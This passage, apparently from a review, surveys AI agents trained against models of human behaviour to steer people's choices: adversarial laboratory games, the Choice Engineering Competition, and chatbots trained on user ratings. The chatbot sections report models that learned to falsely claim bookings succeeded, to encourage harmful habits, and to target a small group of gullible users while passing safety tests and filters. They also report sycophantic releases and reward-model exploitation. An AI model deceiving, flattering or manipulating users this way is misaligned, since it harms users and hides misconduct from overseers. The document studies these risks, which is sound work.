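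A second experiment tested whether an agent could change its partner's strategy for the rest of the game. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, but the partner did not know this. The researchers collected 20 games per layout and trained a network to summarise the partner's recent behaviour in eight numbers, which they added to the agent's state. The agent learned to stand in the way when its partner went for onions and to return to its own work once the partner switched to tomatoes. It earned more than an agent that received the same recent history without the summary.

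To check that the gain came from the partner, the researchers also paired each agent with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the better agent's advantage was not just due to cooking skill. They also report that rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because no soup has been cooked when a game begins, so rewards would rise somewhat with any partner. Although each method was tested in 30 games per layout, the same ten people played them all.

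Offline learning has also worked in a much larger test. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that chose what help to give people who were picking exercises for fictitious patients. It could show an AI recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request, or give none. The researchers gave 142 people a largely random mix of help over 24 questions each. They trained one policy to maximise correct answers on the current question, with γ = 0, and another to maximise what people had learned by a later test, with γ = 0.99. The Q-table had 64 states and four actions, so each entry had about 13 recorded decisions on average.

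They tested the policies on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both tests, the policy trained for immediate accuracy beat the standard practice of always showing a recommendation and explanation. But its state recorded whether the AI's suggestion was correct, an unrealistic advantage that let it withhold bad advice. The policy trained for learning did no better than standard practice at teaching people. In the first test it taught one group more than the accuracy policy did, but the second test did not reproduce that result. With so little data, the delayed effect on learning was harder to detect than the immediate effect on answers.

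### Extrapolation error

An agent that learns from fixed data will often face choices that the data do not cover. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for the mistakes that result when training relies on estimated values for state-action pairs that nobody has tried.

Suppose the reminder app's records show that people walk after 30% of morning reminders and 25% of evening ones. The app has never sent a reminder at 3 a.m., but a neural network produces an estimate for every input, and its estimate for 3 a.m. is 60% when the true rate is 2%. Because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will send reminders at 3 a.m. If there are many untried actions, some estimates will be too high by chance, and picking the highest estimate favors those.

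The error then spreads to earlier decisions. The agent values tomorrow at 0.60 when the best real option is worth 0.30, so with γ = 0.9 it overestimates the value of today's actions by 0.27. A live agent would send a few reminders at night, see that they failed, and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can train indefinitely without discovering the error.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on records of Atari video games. They did worse than both an agent that learned by playing and the policy that had produced the records. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates. Estimates that swing or keep climbing during training are therefore a warning sign that can be seen before anyone uses the policy.

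The usual remedy is to keep the agent close to its data. Batch-constrained learning restricts it to actions like those in the records. Conservative Q-learning, which Hong and colleagues used, lowers the estimated value of actions that aren't in the records. In the reminder example, either method would rule out 3 a.m., but it would also rule out an untried time that would have worked better than the morning. Both methods still allow stitching, because the records contain each piece and only the combination is new.

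Training against a human model leads to the same problem in a different way. The model's predictions are most reliable for situations like those in its training data, but the optimiser moves the agent towards whatever situations the model predicts will score well. If the model wrongly predicts that people respond generously to some odd pattern of payments, the agent will learn to produce that pattern. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's policies could expose the simulated players to payouts outside the human data.

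To guard against this, the researchers designed a loop in which people play games under each new policy, and those games become training data for the next human model. In the common-pool project, the second human model learned from 990 games, including games under the first agent, so its data covered the unusual conditions that the optimiser had created. The researchers also compared simulated games directly with real ones, and the results overlapped closely. If errors in the human model had distorted the agent's policy, the two sets of results would have differed.

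### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

Researchers would like to know how good a new policy is before they try it on anyone. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records that a different policy produced. Let μ be the old policy and π the new one. For each recorded sequence i, multiply together the ratios of the two policies' probabilities for every action taken, then use the product as a weight on the sequence's return Gᵢ:

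V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

Here n is the number of recorded sequences and t runs over the steps in each. A sequence gets a weight above 1 if the new policy would produce it more often than the old one, and below 1 if less often. The estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one might take.

It can still be useless in practice. Suppose a coin toss decided each day whether the old policy sent a reminder, and the new policy always sends one. Over ten days, the chance that a user's record contains ten reminders is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. That record gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other record gets a weight of zero. With 1,024 users, the expected number of matching records is one, and there is a 37% chance of having none, in which case the estimated value is zero. If there is exactly one, the whole estimate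 depends on how much that person happened to walk.

Even if every matching user had the same return, the weights would make the estimate very noisy. The researchers would need about 409,000 users to bring its standard error down to 5% of the true value, compared with 400 for a single day's decision.

Smaller policy changes are much easier to evaluate. If the new policy sends a reminder with probability 0.6 instead of always, each day's ratio is either 1.2 or 0.8, so every record keeps a nonzero weight. On the same assumption of equal returns, about 190 users are enough for the ten-day estimate. Statisticians can also reduce the noise by weighting each day's reward only by the decisions made up to that day, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The second method introduces some bias in small samples, and neither can supply information about sequences missing from the records.

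Researchers can instead predict the new policy's results with a human model or with the learned Q-values. This avoids the exploding weights, but the prediction depends on the model's accuracy, and extrapolation error can make a bad policy look excellent. With the weights, researchers can at least tell when an estimate is unreliable, because they can count how many records support it.

The weighting method also needs the probability of each action under the old policy. An app that randomises its actions can record these probabilities when it acts. When two people cook together in a video game, the probabilities of their actions aren't known, so researchers would have to estimate them.

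### Learning live

An agent that learns from live interactions can correct its own extrapolation errors. It does not need a prior dataset, although designers often use one to choose a reasonable starting policy. To keep learning, it has to continue trying actions that look inferior.

Each of those trials affects a real person. A 3 a.m. reminder disturbs no one in a simulator, but a live agent learns that it is a bad idea by waking people up. Designers can exclude such actions in advance, limit how often the agent explores, or set a minimum and maximum probability for each action. Health researchers who run live trials commonly need such limits. A later section describes how they measure the effects of individual messages.

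Data also arrive slowly, at only a few decisions per participant per week in LowSalt4Life 2. With so few responses, large updates may let a few unusual days change the policy, while requiring strong evidence for each update may leave the policy almost unchanged by the end of the study. Simulated reruns from different random starts can show which is happening. If they produce very different policies, the agent is mostly learning noise.

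Live data are also harder to interpret when people adapt to the agent. The responses an agent collects in its third month come from people who have already experienced two months of its decisions. If they now ignore reminders, the agent may learn that reminders never worked, when they actually stopped working because it sent too many. Sending one group reminders at a fixed, low rate throughout would help distinguish the two explanations.

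## Steering choices in laboratory games

Researchers can train an agent against a model of human behavior for any goal, including one that works against the people it will face. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this for three short online games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In the first, they trained the agent to make people prefer one of two equally good options, and in the second, to make people commit errors. In the third, people entrusted money to the agent, and the researchers trained one version to keep as much as possible and another to share it fairly.

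### Two options with equal prizes

The first game is a two-armed bandit, in which a person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. Before each choice, the agent puts a one-cent prize behind the left square, the right square, both or neither. After choosing, the person sees a smiley face if they won the prize and a sad face if they didn't, but doesn't see what was behind the other square. One square is the target, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time the person picks it.

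The agent must put exactly 25 prizes behind each square, so it controls only their timing. Without this rule, it could put them all behind the target. With the rule, a person who always picks the same square wins 25 cents, whichever square it is.

The researchers fitted their human model to 484 people who had played without an agent trying to steer them. The model is a small recurrent network. Dezfouli and colleagues used ten units for this game, so the network condenses everything a person has done and won so far into ten numbers. After each trial, it updates those numbers and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training minimises

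L = −Σ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the choice a person actually made, and the sum runs over all people and trials. A network that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69 per choice. A network that gave 80% to the choice the person made has a loss of 0.22 on that trial, and one that gave it 20% has a loss of 1.61. The researchers kept the network small partly to limit extrapolation error in situations that the 484 people had never met.

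They then froze the human model and trained a deep Q-network against it. This agent takes the model's ten numbers, its predicted probabilities, the trial number and the count of prizes already used on each side, and estimates the return for each of the four ways to place prizes. They tried 18 combinations of training settings and kept the agent that did best in 2,000 simulated games.

Finally, 157 new people played against the agent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The human model no longer made choices, but after each person's click it used the click and its outcome to update its ten numbers. The agent was closed-loop because it received these updated numbers before placing the next prizes.

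People chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% in simulation. The researchers suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. The agent may also have exploited errors in the human model.

Nobody in this test played without the agent, but the result can be compared with what would happen if the prizes were placed at random. If a coin toss also decided which square was the target, people would then choose the target half the time on average, even if most of them preferred the left. The agent's influence is therefore about 20 percentage points relative to random placement. If the target were always on the same side, a general preference for that side would also affect the result, but it would have to be very strong to explain 20 points.

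The 50% baseline applies only to the average. Someone who picked the target 95 times may have followed the prizes, or may have ignored them and clicked the same square throughout.

### Hiding the other option's prizes

The researchers ran the agent against the human model and examined individual games. In one, the agent began by putting prizes behind the target in an unbroken run. Once the simulated player was consistently choosing the target, the agent began putting prizes behind the other square, where the player would not find them. It rewarded the target only now and then, which saved prizes for later without changing the player's choices much. When the player began choosing the other square, the agent brought the player back with a short burst of target prizes.

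Another simulated player tended to alternate between squares, so after trying the other square and finding nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The agent used that trial to put a prize behind the square the player had just left.

By timing the prizes, the agent can sharply reduce how many a player finds on the other square. Suppose a player picks the target on 70 of 100 trials. If the other square's 25 prizes fell at random, the player would find about seven or eight of them, and each would be a reason to pick that square again. If the agent instead places all 25 on trials when the player picks the target, the player finds none and may conclude that the other square never has a prize. Players cannot see this happening. A later section covers a 2026 method for detecting such steering from logs.

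These tactics depend on how the player learns. Psychologists use a simple form of Q-learning as a theory of human choice, in which a person keeps one estimate for each square and updates it after choosing that square:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a prize and 0 for no prize, and α sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. The estimate for the unchosen square does not change, so a square that has become unattractive after giving no prize stays that way until the person tries it again.

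Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second agent against simulated players of this kind, who chose the target 73.4% of the time. In the first half of the game, this agent used far fewer prizes, putting only a few behind the target and none behind the other square. That was enough to keep the chance of a target choice at about 70% to 80%. It used up the other square's prizes towards the end, when the player was likely to pick the target, and added more prizes behind the target to offset any that the player found behind the other square.

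The researchers then swapped the opponents. The agent trained on human data got simulated Q-learners to make the target choice only 55.2% of the time, and the agent trained on Q-learners got the human model to do so 58.1% of the time. The second result was 8 points above chance, less than a third of the 26 points the matched agent achieved in simulation. The swap involved no real people, so it shows how much the two models differ rather than how people would respond to a mismatched agent.

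A model of human choices can also predict them fairly well and still be useless for training an agent. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests a model that picks one option at random and keeps choosing it with a fixed probability. In a bandit game where the better option occasionally changes, this model predicted people's choices reasonably well, but its simulated choices did not resemble theirs. An agent trained against it would learn nothing about steering, because prizes have no effect on what the model chooses.

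### Causing errors without watching the player

The second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, they press the space bar if they see a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing if they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape must appear on 10% of trials, but the agent chooses which ones. Its objective is to cause as many errors as possible.

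This agent is open-loop. Its only inputs are the trial number and how many of each shape it has already shown, so it has no information about how a particular person is doing. The researchers trained it with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method that adjusts the probability of each action directly. A second network estimates the expected return, and actions that do better than this estimate become more likely.

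The human model was built from the responses of 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. They were more likely to press the bar by mistake later in the session, and the agent learned to show more of the rare shapes towards the end. It did not save them all for the end, which the researchers point out would have required people to stay alert for only a short time.

The 139 people who played against the agent made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 under random order. The agent did this without reacting to any of the players.

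The evidence for this effect is weaker than in the bandit game, because the game's rules don't determine how many errors to expect. The figure of 9.5 comes from a separate group who played earlier, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two orders. If the later group was less attentive, it would have made more errors whatever the order. The researchers also excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors. If the agent's order pushed some people over that limit, excluding them made the effect look smaller than it was. A trial that randomly assigned people to the two orders and counted all of them would avoid both problems.

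### Building trust and using it

The third game has ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor receives 20 units, worth one cent each, and sends any number of them to the agent. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the agent returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

If the person sends x units and the agent returns r, the agent keeps 3x − r and the person ends the round with 20 − x + r. Together they have 20 + 2x, so every unit sent adds two to the total. But the person gains from sending only if the agent returns more than a third of what it receives.

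The researchers fitted a three-unit network to 232 people whose partner made random repayments. They generally sent more after a large repayment. The researchers then trained one agent to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' final totals as equal as possible.

An agent with a horizon of one round would never repay anything, because repaying benefits it only by bringing in larger investments later. If a person sends all 20 units, the agent receives 60, and returning 75% costs it 45. The selfish agent learned to repay generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. When an early investment was very small, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger one. It returned nothing in the tenth round because no more investments would follow.

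The fair agent received a reward only at the end of the game, equal to minus the difference between the two players' totals. When a person sent ten units, the agent returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left each player with roughly 20. A person who sends four units keeps 16 while the agent receives only 12, so the person finishes the round ahead even if the agent returns nothing. The agent needed larger investments to close this gap. In the early rounds it therefore made high repayments even on small investments, which temporarily put the person further ahead. Later it repaid in proportion to what the person sent. Investments rose over the rounds.

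With 209 new people, the selfish agent earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. With another 155, the fair agent ended with a smaller gap between the totals than either of the others. These results show that each agent achieved its objective, but they overstate its influence on people. Random repayments return half the money on average, so a partner that kept more would earn more even if people invested the same amounts. The fair agent could also narrow the gap just by choosing its own repayments well. The amounts people invested are a better measure of influence, and their rise under the fair agent is evidence of it, although the three groups were again separate samples.

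*Learning to Lie* (2025) applies a similar method to an AI adviser that tries to harm the team it advises. The researchers model how the adviser's influence changes with its recent record of right and wrong answers, then plan its advice several rounds ahead. In one version, the adviser's reward is based only on the difference between the team's expected score with and without it. A more flexible machine-learning model of the team could not provide the score without the adviser, so the researchers used a different reward when training against that model.

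### The Choice Engineering Competition

The bandit game came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein had announced the year before in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants had to place 25 prizes behind each option over 100 trials, as Dezfouli's agent did. The winner was the entry whose players chose the target most often.

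The contest had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole sequence of prizes in advance, so their entries were open-loop. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could be closed-loop, placing each trial's prizes according to the person's earlier choices.

About 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules satisfy the rules. Nobody could test more than a few on people, but an entrant with a model of choice can search them by simulation. Dan and Loewenstein showed how well this could work if people were Q-learners, and what would happen if the entrant used the wrong model.

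| Schedule, tested on simulated Q-learners | Target choices |
|---|---|
| Static, target's prizes first and the other option's last | 55% |
| Static, designed for Q-learners | 64% |
| Static, designed for a different model (CATIE) | 53% |
| Dynamic, a deep network trained on Q-learners | 70% |
| Dynamic, a deep network trained on CATIE | 52% |

Reacting to the player added 6 points with the right model, but even a deep network did worse than the rule of thumb in the first row when the model was wrong.

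Before the contest, the organisers released data for entrants to tune their models on. The data came from 400 people who had played 20 random schedules that followed the rules, as *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes. The organisers then tested the entries with 3,521 people on Mechanical Turk, assigning each person to a schedule at random. As results came in, they dropped the weaker entries and assigned more people to the stronger ones.

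A schedule designed with CATIE, the model that had done so badly in the simulations, won the static track. CATIE stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev designed it to combine several habits people show when making choices. People sometimes repeat their last choice (inertia), try an option to see what happens (exploration), or follow the direction in which payoffs have been moving (trend).

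The contingent average is the part that differs most from Q-learning. It values an option by how often it gave a prize after similar outcomes. Suppose the left square has given a prize, nothing, a prize, nothing, a prize, nothing. It has given a prize half the time overall, but a prize followed every earlier miss, so the contingent average for the next trial is 100%. A Q-learner would have lowered its estimate after the last miss.

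CATIE's designers had evidence that people look for patterns in this way. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) analysed many learning experiments in which a risky option occasionally paid well. After a rare success, people were relatively likely to choose that option again on the next trial. That likelihood fell to a minimum on the trial after that, rose for about 15 trials and then fell again. In a Q-learner, by contrast, a prize only ever makes the option more attractive. The paper attributes the changes in people's choices to their search for patterns interacting with two other tendencies. Surprising outcomes prompt people to change what they are doing, and a bad experience keeps them away from an option, so they don't find out if it improves. The second tendency, known as the hot stove effect, makes hidden prizes useful to an agent.

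Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition, though its lead over the best intuitive schedule was small. *Behind RaCaS*, an entrant's account, describes a static schedule that put the target's prizes early and the other option's prizes late, or when people had just won and were unlikely to switch. It reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result.

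### RaCaS

The same team won the dynamic track with RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), a program whose rules they wrote by hand. Colleagues who tested the team's static schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team decided to give people a pattern to work out. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

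RaCaS rewards clicks on the target at regular intervals. For the first 11 trials, every second click on the target wins a prize. The interval then grows to every third click, then every fourth, and by trial 41 every fifth. From trial 61 it shortens again. If the person tries the other option, the pattern pauses until they return to the target. After ten clicks in a row without a prize, the program switches to an easier pattern.

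The program assigns prizes to the other option only on trials when the target also has a prize and the person seems committed to the target, or at the end of the game, when it has to use up whatever remains of the 25.

The 262 people assigned to RaCaS made the target choice 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry in either track. The team submitted two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. Each version beat the static winner by about 5 points. This is good evidence that reacting to people can help, because the organisers assigned people to schedules at random. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reacting, because RaCaS and the static winner are also based on different ideas.

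How often people chose the target varied a lot. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time.

Players under RaCaS won about 25 prizes on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, and the rest won 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people gave up money to keep the pattern going. Players would also have won about 25 prizes under a random schedule, so RaCaS left them no worse off by that comparison. They did win fewer than people under the other entries, who won roughly 29 or 30 because those schedules left more prizes where players could find them.

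Regularity may not be what attracted people. RaCaS also hides the other option's prizes, and Dezfouli's agent reached the same level by learning to hide prizes, though nobody told it to create a pattern. On average, RaCaS players found roughly 19 of the target's prizes and six or seven of the other option's. The target gave a prize on about 27% of clicks and the other option on about 21%, and the difference was greater early on, when the other option gave none. A player who followed the better record would have favoured the target.

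Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether people liked predicting the prizes, liked feeling in control, or had some other motive, such as avoiding uncertainty. They argue that standard reinforcement learning models can't explain why structure appeals to people. CATIE might do better, since its contingent average responds to alternating sequences like the one at the start of RaCaS. A schedule with the same number of prizes and the same hiding places but irregular intervals would show how much the pattern contributes.

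### A learned agent and a hand-written rule

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' paper, concludes that using quantitative models was the most successful way to shape behaviour in their task. That is true of the static track, but RaCaS, whose designers started from a psychological hunch, scored higher than the static winner.

RaCaS also did as well as the deep network, with 69.8% target choices against 70%. Both experiments used the same rules, recruited people on Mechanical Turk and paid 40 cents plus a cent per prize. But they ran at different times, and people weren't randomly assigned to the two programs. Even if the two groups were alike, samples of 157 and 262 are too small to rule out a difference of about 3 points in either direction.

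The near tie shows that people can steer others this strongly without training a neural network. Koster and colleagues' simple sharing rule also matched their trained agent's total, but they derived it by studying the agent. The RaCaS team came up with their rule by watching people play.

This does not show that learning is unnecessary in general. Dezfouli and colleagues used much the same procedure in three games, and in each one the agent found its own tactics. RaCaS would not help in the trust game, where designing a strategy by hand would require a new idea about how people respond to repayments. The 70% figure may not be a limit either. RaCaS's designers chose many of its settings arbitrarily and expect that tuning would improve it, and a more accurate human model might improve the deep network.

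### What short games leave out

A player in the bandit game can win at most 50 cents, so many may not have thought hard about their choices. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) tested whether higher stakes matter in a similar game, with 100 trials and two options that paid at different average rates. Its measure of people's tendency to explore was 0.312 with higher stakes and 0.345 without, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.721). People explored too much in both conditions. This suggests small payments don't fully explain people's choices, but nobody in that study tried to steer the players. A person with more to lose might check the other square more often, and so find some of the hidden prizes.

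The agents also controlled almost everything the players could learn. In the bandit game, players could find out whether a square gave a reward only by clicking it. Someone choosing between two real products can read reviews or ask a friend, which would make it much harder to hide one product's good points.

Players start the game with no strong attachment to either square. The agent changes their choices by changing what they believe about the prizes, while their goal of winning money stays the same. Choosing the target 70% of the time is therefore clear evidence of influence, but not of a change in preferences. To test for such a change, researchers could tell players afterwards that both squares now pay equally often, then see whether they still favour the target.

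Each person also played only one session. In the driving studies described earlier, people began to counter a robot's tactics within a few dozen encounters. The selfish agent in the trust game relies on people not knowing that it will stop repaying. Someone who had already played against it might send nothing in the last round of a second game, or distrust it from the start.

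## Training chatbots on the reactions of users

A chatbot built on a large language model has a decision problem of the same form as the agent's in the trust game, but it chooses among all the replies it could write instead of five repayments. The state is the conversation so far plus any stored information about the user, and the action is the next reply. The user's answer becomes part of the next state. The policy is the language model, which gives every possible reply a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward replies more likely.

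The reward can come from a rating such as a thumbs-up, from continued use, or from a measured change in what the user believes. Rewarding ratings or continued use can create an incentive to influence the user, while rewarding a change of belief makes influence the objective.

### Which reply earned the reward?

A user who gives a thumbs-up after the fifth reply may be reacting to something in the second. Researchers call the problem of dividing a reward among earlier actions "credit assignment".

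The simplest solution is to give every reply the score of the whole conversation. Good replies appear more often in high-scoring conversations, so mistakes in the credit average out, but only over many conversations. A developer can instead take a recorded conversation, have the model write just the next reply, and score that reply alone. The model can learn from this score more easily, but a question that helps three turns later gets no credit for that unless the score predicts later effects. If the developer can measure the user's reaction after every turn, each reply can get credit for the changes that follow it.

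### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful replies, and built four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the trained model did |
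|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or violence | Encouraged it |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Reported a successful booking, or cast doubt on the user's plan |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead |
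| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. A separate copy of Llama then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did so. Unlike the human models in earlier sections, these simulated users were general-purpose language models following written instructions.

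In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations in which it wrote one or two replies. The researchers averaged the ratings within each conversation, then treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

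Every reply received the same label as the conversation it was part of. If the model falsely confirmed a booking and then politely asked whether the user needed anything else, a high average rating reinforced both replies.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The starting model had rarely behaved this way, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. KTO sampled replies at random and reinforced small differences that raised the rating, with no special means of searching for harmful strategies. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma-2, a family of Google models, including one more than three times Llama's size.

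### Targeting 2% of users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a gambling habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The others, described as independent, rated it poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

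Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 4. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.86 points. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points. This gain is tiny, but a policy that can tell the groups apart can get it without lowering the other users' ratings.

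Training on the extremes can also magnify a small group's effect. The top sixteenth is 6.25% of conversations, so if a developer pooled all users and the gameable 2% gave the highest ratings, that 2% would supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

The model could learn which users were gameable without reading that they were gullible. In a version where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the description with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the difference even faster. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the only clues came later in the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

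This selectivity makes the problem hard to find. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) were the same as before. Checking real conversations at random might also miss the problem. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

### How the remedies fared

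Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The models scored better on the public tests, however, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the safe examples had worked.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

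In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to report false bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and the filter was worse at recognising this. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed the filter.

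The study's main limitation is that all its users were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action in the action-advice setting had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements are unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since only a small minority of real people would have to reward harmful replies. That minority would also have to leave clues that a model could detect in sparse, noisy ratings.

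The study also doesn't show that a longer horizon makes manipulation worse. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on ratings from users, then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. The update was for ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

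OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update as an extra reward signal, and also changed how it used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. This is the company's diagnosis, not an experimental result. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the ratings and one without.

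OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The user test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the model's sycophancy to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for changing what satisfies people.

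Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential" had a higher proportion of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The term means a risk of undermining users' own judgement or control over their choices. The comparison doesn't show that the risky content caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. But it suggests that training on those ratings wouldn't reliably discourage such content.

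### Training on live engagement at Meta

Meta has gone further in using live reactions, with the stated aim of increasing engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025.

Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models learned from live traffic to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. For each recorded conversation, the developers generated several next replies and kept the highest-scoring one as a training example if it passed a threshold. The models trained on live traffic helped with this selection. The developers found user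 signals too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they then used the annotators' preferences to guide reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning kept a recorded conversation fixed and optimised only the next reply. But predicting whether the user will continue still makes a reply's score account for one future step, much as Pinterest's predicted rewards did.

In a randomised test, Nie and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The model trained on recent conversations produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than the one trained on conversations with older models. This fits the experience of Koster and colleagues, who refitted their model of human behaviour with games played under the latest policy.

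The developers also tested each of the eight public releases for a week against the model then in use, and seven increased engagement. The fourteenth version raised "breadth", a measure of how regularly people engaged, by 8.8%, and "depth", the amount of engagement among active users, by 11.2%. Breadth is the more reliable measure of influence, because depth can fall when a better model attracts extra light users, even if nobody chats less.

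The twelfth version was the exception, with breadth barely changed and depth down 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Training had exploited errors in the reward model, and the replies had filled with emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat such a rate above 65% as a warning.

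These tests are good evidence that training changed how much people used the characters, compared with the previous version. They don't show whether the extra use was good for users. The developers tracked refusals, preachiness, emojis and other features of the replies, but their list of measures doesn't include sycophancy or users' wellbeing.

### The style people choose and its effects over weeks

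Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared people's choices with later outcomes. They made three chatbots by instructing GPT-4o to affirm the user's views, stay neutral, or challenge the user. In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with all three, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

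In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

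This effect is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers found no significant difference in time spent with other people or in feeling understood by them. They had also chosen topics where uncritical agreement was likely to be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Even so, a developer who trained on ratings after each conversation would favour the sycophantic chatbot, because the ratings would not reflect the lower social satisfaction.

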